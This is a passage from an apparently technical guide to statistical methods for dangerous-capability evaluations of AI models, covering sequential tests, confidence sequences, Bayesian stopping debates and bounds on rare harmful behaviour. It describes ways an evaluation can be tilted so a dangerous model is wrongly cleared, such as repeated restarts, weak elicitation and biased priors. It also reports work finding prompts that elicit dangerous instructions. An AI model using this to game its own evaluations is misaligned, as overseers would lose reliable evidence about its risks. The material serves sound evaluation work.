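Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 20%. The evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of runs and stops as soon as the interval excludes 20%. With a single check, the interval excludes 20% in 5% of evaluations. This rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty. When the interval excludes 20%, it lies below 20% about half the time, and the developer then wrongly skips the stricter safeguards.

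In a fixed test, later results dilute an unusual streak at the start. An evaluator who stops during the streak never collects those results. With no limit on the number of looks, the interval is certain to exclude the true rate eventually.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s, when he was looking for cheaper ways to control quality in factories. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two success rates, here 10% and 20%. After each run, the evaluator updates a running total, the log evidence:

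- a success adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693;
- a failure adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.

For error rates of 5% in both directions, the test stops when the total reaches +2.94 or −2.94, where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). The developer applies the stricter safeguards if the total reaches the upper boundary and may skip them if it reaches the lower one.

When the test stops at the upper boundary, the results are at least 19 times as probable under a rate of 20% as under 10%. If the model's rate is 20%, the test stops there about 95% of the time, so if the rate is 10%, it can stop there at most about 95%/19 = 5% of the time. The same argument works for the lower boundary.

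Wald also found a simple approximation for the test's average length. At a true rate of 10%, the total changes by 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.0367 per run on average. When the test stops, the total is −2.94 in 95% of cases and +2.94 in 5%, an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0367 gives 72 runs.

| True success rate | Average number of runs | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | over 99.9% |
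| 10% | 72 | 95% |
| 15% | 105 | 43% |
| 20% | 60 | 5% |
| 30% | 23 | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 8 | under 0.1% |

The fixed test with the same error rates needs 133 runs in every row. The approximation ignores that the last run can carry the total past the boundary, so the true averages are slightly higher. At a rate of 60%, for example, the true average is about 9 runs. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two rates the test compares.

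The evaluator does not have to forecast the size of the jump, and the test ends soonest when the jump is largest. The calculation does not use the predecessor's results either, since the 10% comes from the developer's wish to be fairly sure of clearing a model with that rate.

A single test can take much longer than the average. The hardest case is a true rate of about 14.5%, where the log evidence does not tend to move in either direction. More than a quarter of tests at that rate take over 133 runs. The evaluator can set a maximum number of runs and apply the safeguards if the test reaches it. This does not increase the chance of clearing a dangerous model.

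Wald's test produces a decision but a poor estimate of the success rate. If the log evidence first reaches the upper boundary on run 20, the model has solved exactly 7 of 20 items, or 35%, even if its true rate is 20%. An evaluator who also needs the success rate has to correct the estimate or continue the test.

### Looking only a few times

Checking after every run is awkward when evaluators run tasks in large batches. In a *group-sequential design*, the evaluator plans a small number of looks at the data and uses a stricter cutoff to compensate for testing more than once. With five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, Pocock's design requires a *p*-value below about 0.016 at every look. (The *p*-value is the probability of results at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.) O'Brien and Fleming's design requires about 0.000005 at the first look and 0.04 at the last. It rarely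 stops at the first look, but its maximum sample is only about 3% larger than that of a fixed test with 90% power, compared with about 21% for Pocock's.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applied Pocock's design to stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the benchmark's 14,400 questions, and estimating it to within 1.5 points took about half.

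In their comparison of 1,000 pairs of strong models, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the questions, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, and a fixed test with 1,200 questions separated 55%. The sequential test had an advantage in that comparison because it could continue through the whole benchmark when a pair was close.

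One of Arviv and colleagues' stopping rules resembles the developer's rule in the running example. They dropped any model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within ±2 points. This removed 86 models early and cut the total share of questions used from 50% to 30%. They point out that the design assumes independent results and a planned number of looks at the data, and that a repeated test may stop at a different point.

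### Betting against a success rate

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, and the last interval is still valid. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Statisticians now often explain it as a game of chance.

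Suppose a gambler wants to show that the success rate is not *m*. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each run. If *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the run multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(*x* − *m*)

A positive λ is a bet on more successes than expected under *m*, and a negative λ is a bet on fewer. The stake λ must stay between −1/(1 − *m*) and 1/*m* so that the capital cannot fall below zero. The stake may depend only on earlier results.

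If the true rate is *m*, this factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so no strategy makes money on average. The capital then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result called *Ville's inequality*. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than the starting capital of 1 on average. The evaluator can therefore reject the rate *m* at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20, however often the evaluator has checked the results.

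Wald's test is a special case. With *m* = 20%, a constant stake of −0.625 multiplies the capital by 1.125 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure. The logarithms of these factors are +0.118 and −0.693, which are Wald's steps with the signs reversed. If the developer clears the model only when the capital reaches 20, a model with a true failure rate of 10% needs about 82 runs on average. A model with a failure rate of 20% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared, because betting against failures cannot make money on average at that rate.

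The stake of −0.625 is the best one if the true rate is 10%. An evaluator who has no idea of the rate can divide the starting capital evenly among gamblers who each assume a different rate between 0 and 100%. After *s* successes in *n* runs, their combined capital is

1/((*n* + 1) × P(*s* successes in *n* runs, if the rate is *m*))

The evaluator repeats this game for every possible rate *m*, and the rates against which the capital is below 20 form the confidence sequence. The evaluator can find them by keeping every *m* for which the binomial probability of the observed result is more than 1/(20(*n* + 1)).

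For the predecessor's 10 successes in 100, this gives 2.9% to 22.8%, compared with 4.9% to 17.6% for the fixed-sample interval. Being able to stop at any time requires a wider interval, which would change the decision here because it includes the 20% threshold. A model that keeps solving 10% of its tasks would need about 160 runs before the interval excludes 20%. After a large jump, the extra width hardly matters, because seven successes in the first 12 runs are enough to show that the rate is above 20%.

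Some evaluators want a separate answer for each kind of task, such as cyberattacks on web servers and on phones. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for the overall average with separate sequences for *J* groups, combined afterwards. With equal groups, the combined interval is at least √*J* times as wide as the interval from the single sequence. With four groups, it is at least twice as wide, so the evaluator needs at least about four times as many runs to reach the same conclusion about the average. Separate sequences are worth the extra runs only if the decision depends on the results for individual groups.

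### Using predictions without losing the guarantee

The betting method also works when the evaluator uses predictions to help choose items. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a fixed pool of items. After each draw, it computes an estimate similar to Factorized Active Querying's, but replaces predictions with known results for the items already graded. It then bets on the series of estimates.

An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the items into groups as the test proceeds, and uses the same results to form the groups and to compute the interval. Reusing the results this way can make the intervals unreliable. In a simulation that stopped when the interval was 5 points wide, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the stated 5%. The betting methods missed it 2% to 3% of the time.

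On three public benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer graded items than a standard betting method to reach the same width. A simpler version with no predictions and purely random draws saved 37% to 46%, so much of the gain came from using the known results more efficiently. The method reduces the number of correct answers and human judgements needed, but the model under test still has to answer every item in the pool, because the method uses those answers to decide which items to grade. It therefore helps when grading is expensive but does little to reduce the expense of running the model.

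The pool also has to be large if the evaluator wants to know about a whole class of tasks. *CELEUS* adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the class, which at its default settings is

√(ln(80)/(2*N*))

for a pool of *N* items. The three benchmarks had between 68,000 and 128,000 items, so the margin was about half a point. For the bank of 1,000 dangerous tasks in the running example, it is ±4.7 points. An interval 5 points wide would then be impossible even after grading everything.

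*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) starts from results of older models instead. It uses the same prediction model as Factorized Active Querying and builds two kinds of confidence sequence for the new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. One uses the betting method and the other uses likelihood ratios. For each possible accuracy *m*, the likelihood-ratio method finds the set of success rates on the individual questions that averages *m* and is hardest to tell apart from the predictions. It then measures how much better the predictions explain each new result than those rates do.

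The likelihood-ratio and betting methods both remain valid if the old models are a poor guide, but their intervals narrow more slowly. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood-ratio method was usually faster when given the true success rate on each question. It slowed down more than the betting method when the predictions came from old models that differed from the new one. An evaluator who expects a capability jump therefore has reason to prefer the betting method.

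Drawing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat every rule that used the old results to choose them. This is partly because a question with a very small chance of selection can produce an extreme estimate, so the gambler has to keep the stake small to avoid going broke. Against *m* = 20%, the largest positive stake is 0.83 with uniform draws. If a rule guarantees each question only a twentieth of its uniform chance, the largest positive stake falls to about 0.05, and capital grows much more slowly even when the predictions are good.

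Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary and used synthetic data, so we don't yet know how often uniform draws do better on real benchmarks. Betting with uniform draws was competitive in all five of their practical scenarios, which makes it a reasonable default for an evaluator who doubts the old results.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a free tool called optstop in August 2026. During a test, it computes a 97% *credible interval*, a range that contains the success rate with 97% posterior probability. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, whatever the estimated rate is. It applies one such rule to the repeated runs of each item and another to a whole group of items. It also stops if an interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, because further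 runs would add little.

*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on optstop, tested the tool in nine settings. These covered pass-or-fail scores, ratings and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high performance. Nearly every setting had 200 items with ten runs each. The researcher completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs across all settings, and 59% to 84% in those with pass-or-fail scores. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores on all the runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most.

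The savings from stopping early depend on how many runs were planned. Ten runs on each of 200 items are more than most evaluators need, since repeated runs add little information about the class of tasks. Planning one run per item would cut the number of runs by 90% without any stopping rule. *Optimal stopping*, AISI's announcement of the tool, says that tests with fewer planned runs will save less, but that cutting even a few runs can be worthwhile when each one is long and expensive.

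Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a long series of failures makes the estimate look precise. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. With a uniform prior and no successes, the ordinary rule would stop after about 70 runs and the cautious one after about 350. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but the paper tested it separately.

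A width rule requires far more runs than the developer's decision needs. If the true rate is 60%, narrowing a 97% interval to a width of 5 points takes about 1,800 independent runs, but Wald's test needs only about nine to show that the rate is above 20%. A width rule better suits evaluators who want to publish a score or need a baseline for forecasting the next model.

### The dispute over Bayesian conclusions

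Optstop makes no correction for its repeated looks at the data. *Knowing When to Stop* justifies this with the *Stopping Rule Principle*, which holds that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on why the data collection ended. If a model solves 10 of 100 tasks, the likelihood is proportional to *p*^10 × (1 − *p*)^90 whether the evaluator planned to run 100 tasks or to stop at the tenth success, so the same prior leads to the same posterior.

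*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) defends this view for the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. It calls optional stopping with *p*-values "cheating" but argues that it is harmless with Bayes factors, even if the experimenter keeps the stopping rule secret. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, rely on a similar argument to decide which prompt to run next. On two tests of AI agents, they needed 43% to 44% fewer runs to estimate how many prompts a system handles reliably. Choosing prompts this way helped little on a set of harmful requests, nearly all of which the model treated alike.

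de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that this works only if the prior is a good description of the world. They began by repeating a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had concluded that optional stopping is no problem. In half of the simulated experiments there was no effect, and in the other half the program drew the size of the effect from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The odds proved correct. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for an effect, there really were about ten with an effect for each one without.

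They then tested a common default prior on an imaginary fertiliser. They fixed the effect rather than drawing it from the prior, so that the fertiliser always raised the average height of wheat from 100 to 130 centimetres. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, and with optional stopping they considerably overstated the evidence in experiments that ended early. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states more generally that the odds are correct under any stopping rule, but only on average over the prior.

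In the running example, suppose the evaluator uses a uniform prior and clears the model once the posterior probability of a rate of 20% or more falls below 5%. This rule clears a model with a true rate of exactly 20% in 4.7% of tests if the evaluator checks only once, after 100 runs, but in about 18% of tests if the evaluator checks after every run, up to 100. Thirteen failures at the start are enough to clear the model, and a model with a 20% rate starts that way in 5.5% of tests.

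A Bayesian can reply, as Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues did in defence of borrowing, that a model exactly on the threshold is the worst case. If the true rates of new models were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, fewer than 5% of the models cleared would have true rates of 20% or more, however often the evaluator looked at the data. As with borrowing, this reply depends on how accurate the prior is. The developer's decision therefore needs a correction unless the developer can defend its prior, which it usually can't do after a capability jump.

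The stopping rule can affect even a Bayesian analysis, because some priors depend on the design of the test. The Jeffreys prior, the standard "uninformative" prior for a success rate, takes one form if the evaluator fixes the number of runs and another if the evaluator stops after a fixed number of successes, and the posterior changes with it.

A related weakness of Optstop is that its prior for single items changes with the results, a case the Stopping Rule Principle does not strictly cover. The paper argues that this prior's influence fades quickly and that the important decisions, which are about whole groups of items, use a fixed prior.

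But a fixed prior does not guarantee accurate intervals. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, optstop's pass-or-fail model produced 94% intervals that contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The simulation compared two statistical models, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from early stopping. The shortfall may be partly because the tool averages over the items it has run and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those items. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should not assume that the tool's 97% intervals will contain the true value for the whole class 97% of the time.

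The two sides agree when the null hypothesis is a single rate, such as exactly 20%. The Bayes factor for a uniform prior against that rate then equals the gamblers' combined capital, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis under any stopping rule. An evaluator can keep the Bayesian calculation and hold that chance to 5% by waiting until the Bayes factor reaches 20 instead of acting on the posterior probability.

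### What goes wrong in practice

Stopping early can mislead when the items are not shuffled, because many benchmarks list their tasks by difficulty or topic. If the 25 hardest tasks come first and the model fails them all, Wald's test clears the model after 25 runs, even if it would have solved every later task. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

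Correlated results can make the test clear a model too easily. Suppose the tasks come in families of five, and a model that fails one task in a family fails them all. Five failed families then look like 25 independent failures, which is enough to clear the model. A model that solves 20% of families fails the first five 33% of the time, so the error rate is at least 33% instead of 5%. Repeated runs of one task cause the same problem. An evaluator who cannot limit the test to one task per family can treat each family's average score as a single result. The betting formula accepts any score between 0 and 1, so it works with these averages.

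When many tasks run in parallel, the quick ones finish first, and speed may be related to success. A model may give up on some tasks within minutes but take a day to solve others. The first results would be mostly failures, and the test could clear the model before its successful runs finish. If failed attempts instead use up the whole time limit, the first results would be mostly successes, and the test could wrongly fail the model. To avoid both errors, the evaluator can randomize the task order before the test and process the results in that order, waiting for slow runs where necessary. An evaluator who can't wait can count unfinished runs as successes and clear the model only if it still passes.

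Waiting for each result before starting the next run is also slow. If every run lasts a day, an average of 72 runs one after another would take more than two months, while 133 parallel runs would finish in a day. Running batches of 20 to 30 with a group-sequential design is a reasonable compromise. If some runs are still going when the test stops, a confidence sequence remains valid when their results are added later. With Wald's test, late results can move the log evidence back across the boundary, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether to count them.

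**Changes during the test.** An evaluator may find and repair a fault in the agent software after 40 runs. Those runs measured a different system, so the evaluator has to restart the count of evidence from zero. Restarting is safe if the reason is unrelated to the score. But a developer who restarts whenever the evidence suggests that the model needs safeguards gives a model at the threshold another 5% chance of passing each time. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 40%.

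## Bounding what is rare or has not been seen

Some thresholds are far below 20%. Suppose the developer in the running example also requires the stricter safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 1% of attempts at the most harmful tasks. The evaluator gives the model 100 of these tasks, once each, and it fails them all. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 tasks 37% of the time, so this result is not enough to justify skipping the safeguards.

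### How many clean runs are enough

Call a run *clean* if the event of interest does not occur. In a test for dangerous capabilities the event is a success, and in a test of a safety system it is a failure, but the mathematics is the same. If the event has probability *p* in every run and the runs are independent, *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out the rate *p* at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

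(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed, all clean | Runs needed, at most one event |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For small rates, *n* clean runs put the rate below roughly 3/*n*. They never show that it is zero.

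The test often fails models whose true rate is below the limit. A model at half the limit passes with no successes only 22% of the time, and a model at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. With 473 runs and one success allowed, the second model would pass 92% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before testing, because adding runs after seeing a success raises the error rate.

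### Clustered runs and weak elicitation

The formula assumes that runs are independent. If the 299 tasks come from 30 families, and a model that fails one task in a family fails them all, the evaluator has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the success rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. When every run fails, the results don't vary, so the evaluator can't use them to estimate the correlation within families and has to take it from other tests or count each family once.

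Repeated runs of one task bound the success rate only on that task, so they can miss a behaviour concentrated in a few other prompts. Kher and colleagues therefore also estimate the refusal rate for the worst prompt in a set. They applied their method to 100 harmful prompts and found some that GPT-4o-mini seldom refused. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it, however low the model's average rate of compliance is.

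Memory can also make runs dependent on each other. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats tasks as independent only if each starts in a new session, and it excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

Weak elicitation is a worse problem than clustering because recounting the runs cannot correct it. Suppose the evaluator's set-up lacks a tool, and the model succeeds only a tenth as often without it. A limit of 1% without the tool then means a limit of 10% with it, but the evaluator does not know this ratio. As a partial check, the evaluator can include easier tasks that need the same tools. If the model fails those too, the set-up may be at fault.

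A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many answers to the same prompts and found that a model can occasionally give useful instructions for making dangerous substances in response to prompts it nearly always refuses.

### Software without a track record

Software engineers met the same problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft, trains and power plants. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could support such a claim. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and gave that rate a Gamma prior with parameters *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without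 a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

For a tester with no prior knowledge, this becomes *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so after 1,000 clean hours there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours has to observe a billion first, or start with a strong belief that the software is that good. Similarly, after the 299 clean runs, a uniform prior gives exactly a 50% chance that the next 300 will also be clean.

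Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify a strong initial belief, such as a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the tester starts with a uniform prior, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five acceptable products, this probability is 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth is unacceptable. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software.

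They also considered small improvements to a trusted design, each left in service long enough to build up its own record. This can work if engineers understand how every part affects the whole, but in complex software, a change meant as an improvement may add a new fault. The case for this approach is even weaker for a new frontier model, because the change is large and the old version's record ends when the new one arrives.

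Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per 10-hour flight. At that failure rate, a single failure would take an expected 1 million years or more to appear with one test copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters on average. At that pace, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

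Their calculation has an exception that helps AI evaluators. If a system handles one input a month and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A developer can likewise run many copies of a model at once and try far more short prompts in a day than one user would in years. This helps much less with long agent tasks, because each run may take hours or days and cost a lot.

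Self-driving cars cannot be tested that fast on real roads. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the zero-event formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to support an upper limit equal to that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which supports an upper limit of about 200 times the human rate.

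Estimating a rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, the driving-technology company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for basing such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection applies to the figures in billions of miles but not to the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula.

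### The worst prior consistent with a belief

An evaluator may have some reason to expect a low rate but no basis for a complete prior distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%". Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test, so unjustified details of the prior cannot make the evaluator more confident.

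Suppose the evaluator holds this belief and wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%. If every run is clean, the worst prior has two points:

- The 90% sits at a rate of exactly 0.1%. Clean runs favour lower rates, so any lower position would make the claim look better.
- The remaining 10% sits just above 1%. There it contradicts the claim but survives clean runs better than any higher rate would.

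After *n* clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is at least

0.9 × 0.999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.99^*n*)

Confidence reaches 95% after 83 clean runs, but this number depends heavily on the evaluator's initial belief. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident needs 326 clean runs, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 569. Both need more than the 299 runs in the ordinary test.

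The test needs fewer runs at 90%, but the developer can rely on it only if the initial belief is sound, because a model with a true rate of 1% completes 83 clean runs 43% of the time. Evaluators face the same trade-off when they use a predecessor's results.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) proved this form of the result in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* and applied it to RAND's example. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles, instead of 275 million, to claim that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The method also requires many runs when the claim is close to the rate in the initial belief. In the evaluator's example with 90% confidence, it takes more runs than the ordinary test for any limit below about 0.13%.

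The theorem also covers tests with a few failures. The worst place for the 90% may then be the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because the observed failures would be unlikely at such a low rate.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) show how an assessor's conclusion can account for doubts about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that future runs will be clean. For the evaluator with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the worst-case chance of 1,000 more clean runs after 300 clean ones is about 35%.

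For safety software, the initial belief can come from engineers' thorough checks of a simple design. Evaluators of frontier models have little comparable evidence about what a model cannot do, so the obvious source for their initial belief is the predecessor's record.

### When the new system is thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues worked out what such a record can support in their 2020 paper on replacing software. They let the assessor state two beliefs:

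- a confidence of 1 − α that the old system's failure rate is at most *p*_A;
- a confidence of *c* that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

The assessor assumes nothing else about the new system. The method then finds the highest average failure rate the new system could have after *n* clean tests, under every joint prior for the two failure rates that fits these beliefs.

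The table uses one of their examples, with 99% confidence that the old rate is at most 0.1% and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. The last column uses a uniform prior instead of information about the old system.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case average failure rate | Average with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
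| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most when the new system has had few tests. After 1,000 clean tests it no longer helps, and after 10,000 the worst-case rate is ten times the rate estimated from the new tests alone. The worst-case rate can never fall below 0.1%, because the old system's rate might be exactly 0.1% and the new system might be only as good. The assessor can remove this floor by justifying a nonzero probability that the old system has no faults. If that probability is 50%, the worst-case rate after 10,000 clean tests is 0.0037%.

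A simpler approach is to use the old system's whole distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, whose mean is 0.1%. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, using that distribution as the prior gives an average failure rate of 0.0009%. The worst case is 0.0026%, about three times as high.

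The replacement for a bad system may be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many tests and still fail later. Copying the old system's distribution leaves out this possibility and treats the replacement as equally bad, so clean tests rule out a faulty replacement too quickly.

For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator needs the opposite assumption, that the new model is *no more capable* than its predecessor. An evaluator might be 90% confident of that for a compressed copy, but hardly for a new generation. At 90% confidence, the first rows of the table apply. If confidence in the assumption is no greater than the doubt about the old record (here 1%), the worst-case average stays at 100% however many clean tests follow, and the evaluator has to use the ordinary zero-event test instead.

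The original argument fits safeguards better, for instance when a developer replaces a filter that blocks harmful requests with one it believes to be stronger. But the new filter must face the same kind of requests as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also covers an unchanged system in a new environment that is supposedly no more demanding. Engineers wrongly assumed this when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5. A filter with a good record on one model may face new attacks when it protects a much stronger model.

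Putting a number on *c* is difficult in any case. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical assessment in which anyone had done so.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

The methods so far use only whether each run was clean. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts looks clean in almost any one run, but its elicitation probability shows how close the model is to the behaviour.

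They then extrapolate the highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts. Each probability *p* is converted to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that when ψ is high, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

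Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduces −ln *p* by a third. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, in 100,000 about 1.7%, and in a million about 6.5%.

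Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

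| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extrapolating the highest scores | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The factors are averages on a logarithmic scale, so some large misses raise them. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

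The results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term for making the substance. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method correctly forecast whether that probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. But this took at least 100 answers to each prompt, which would be very expensive for long agent tasks.

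The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, trying every prompt once has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

This method is useful when earlier versions are a poor guide, because it needs results only from the new model. It still assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their forecasts also went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test and had no error margins. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go six orders of magnitude beyond the data, using a line fitted to ten points.

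## Bayesian methods and design of experiments compared

Design of experiments and Bayesian statistics serve different purposes, though testers sometimes treat them as rivals. Testers use design of experiments to decide which tasks to run, under which conditions and in what order, and Bayesian inference to interpret the resulting data. An evaluator can run a factorial design in random order and then analyse the results with a prior.

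Statisticians disagree mainly about whether the conclusion should rest on random sampling, randomised conditions and a known error rate, or on a prior combined with the results. In a test of reasonable size, the choice matters little unless the prior contains information from outside the test. With 100 tasks and a uniform prior, the evaluator in the running example would clear the model after 13 successes or fewer, the same cutoff as in the ordinary test. With the robust prior, which gives the predecessor's results an initial weight of 80%, the cutoff rises to 18, so the choice of method changes the decision only if the model solves 14 to 18 tasks.

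| | Designed test with a fixed error rate | Bayesian analysis with an informative prior |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before testing | Threshold, sampling plan, cutoff | Threshold, sampling plan, statistical model, prior |
| Guarantee | Clears a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time | Correct probabilities on average, if new models' rates really follow the prior |
| Effect of a jump | Error rate holds, but the test may be too small | A prior based on the predecessor pulls the estimate down |
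| How a developer could tilt it | Weak elicitation, or repeating the test until the model passes | The same, and also the choice of prior |
| With only 20 runs | Clears only a model that solves nothing | Clears after up to 3 successes (robust prior), but wrongly clears a model at the threshold 41% of the time |

### The case for a prior

A developer wants to know how likely it is that the new model is above the threshold, and only a posterior gives that probability directly. Bayesian models can also share information between groups of tasks, which helps when each run is expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this case for AI evaluations and comes with free software for such analyses.

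Their hierarchical models move the estimate for each group of tasks towards the common average, and move it furthest for groups with few results. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

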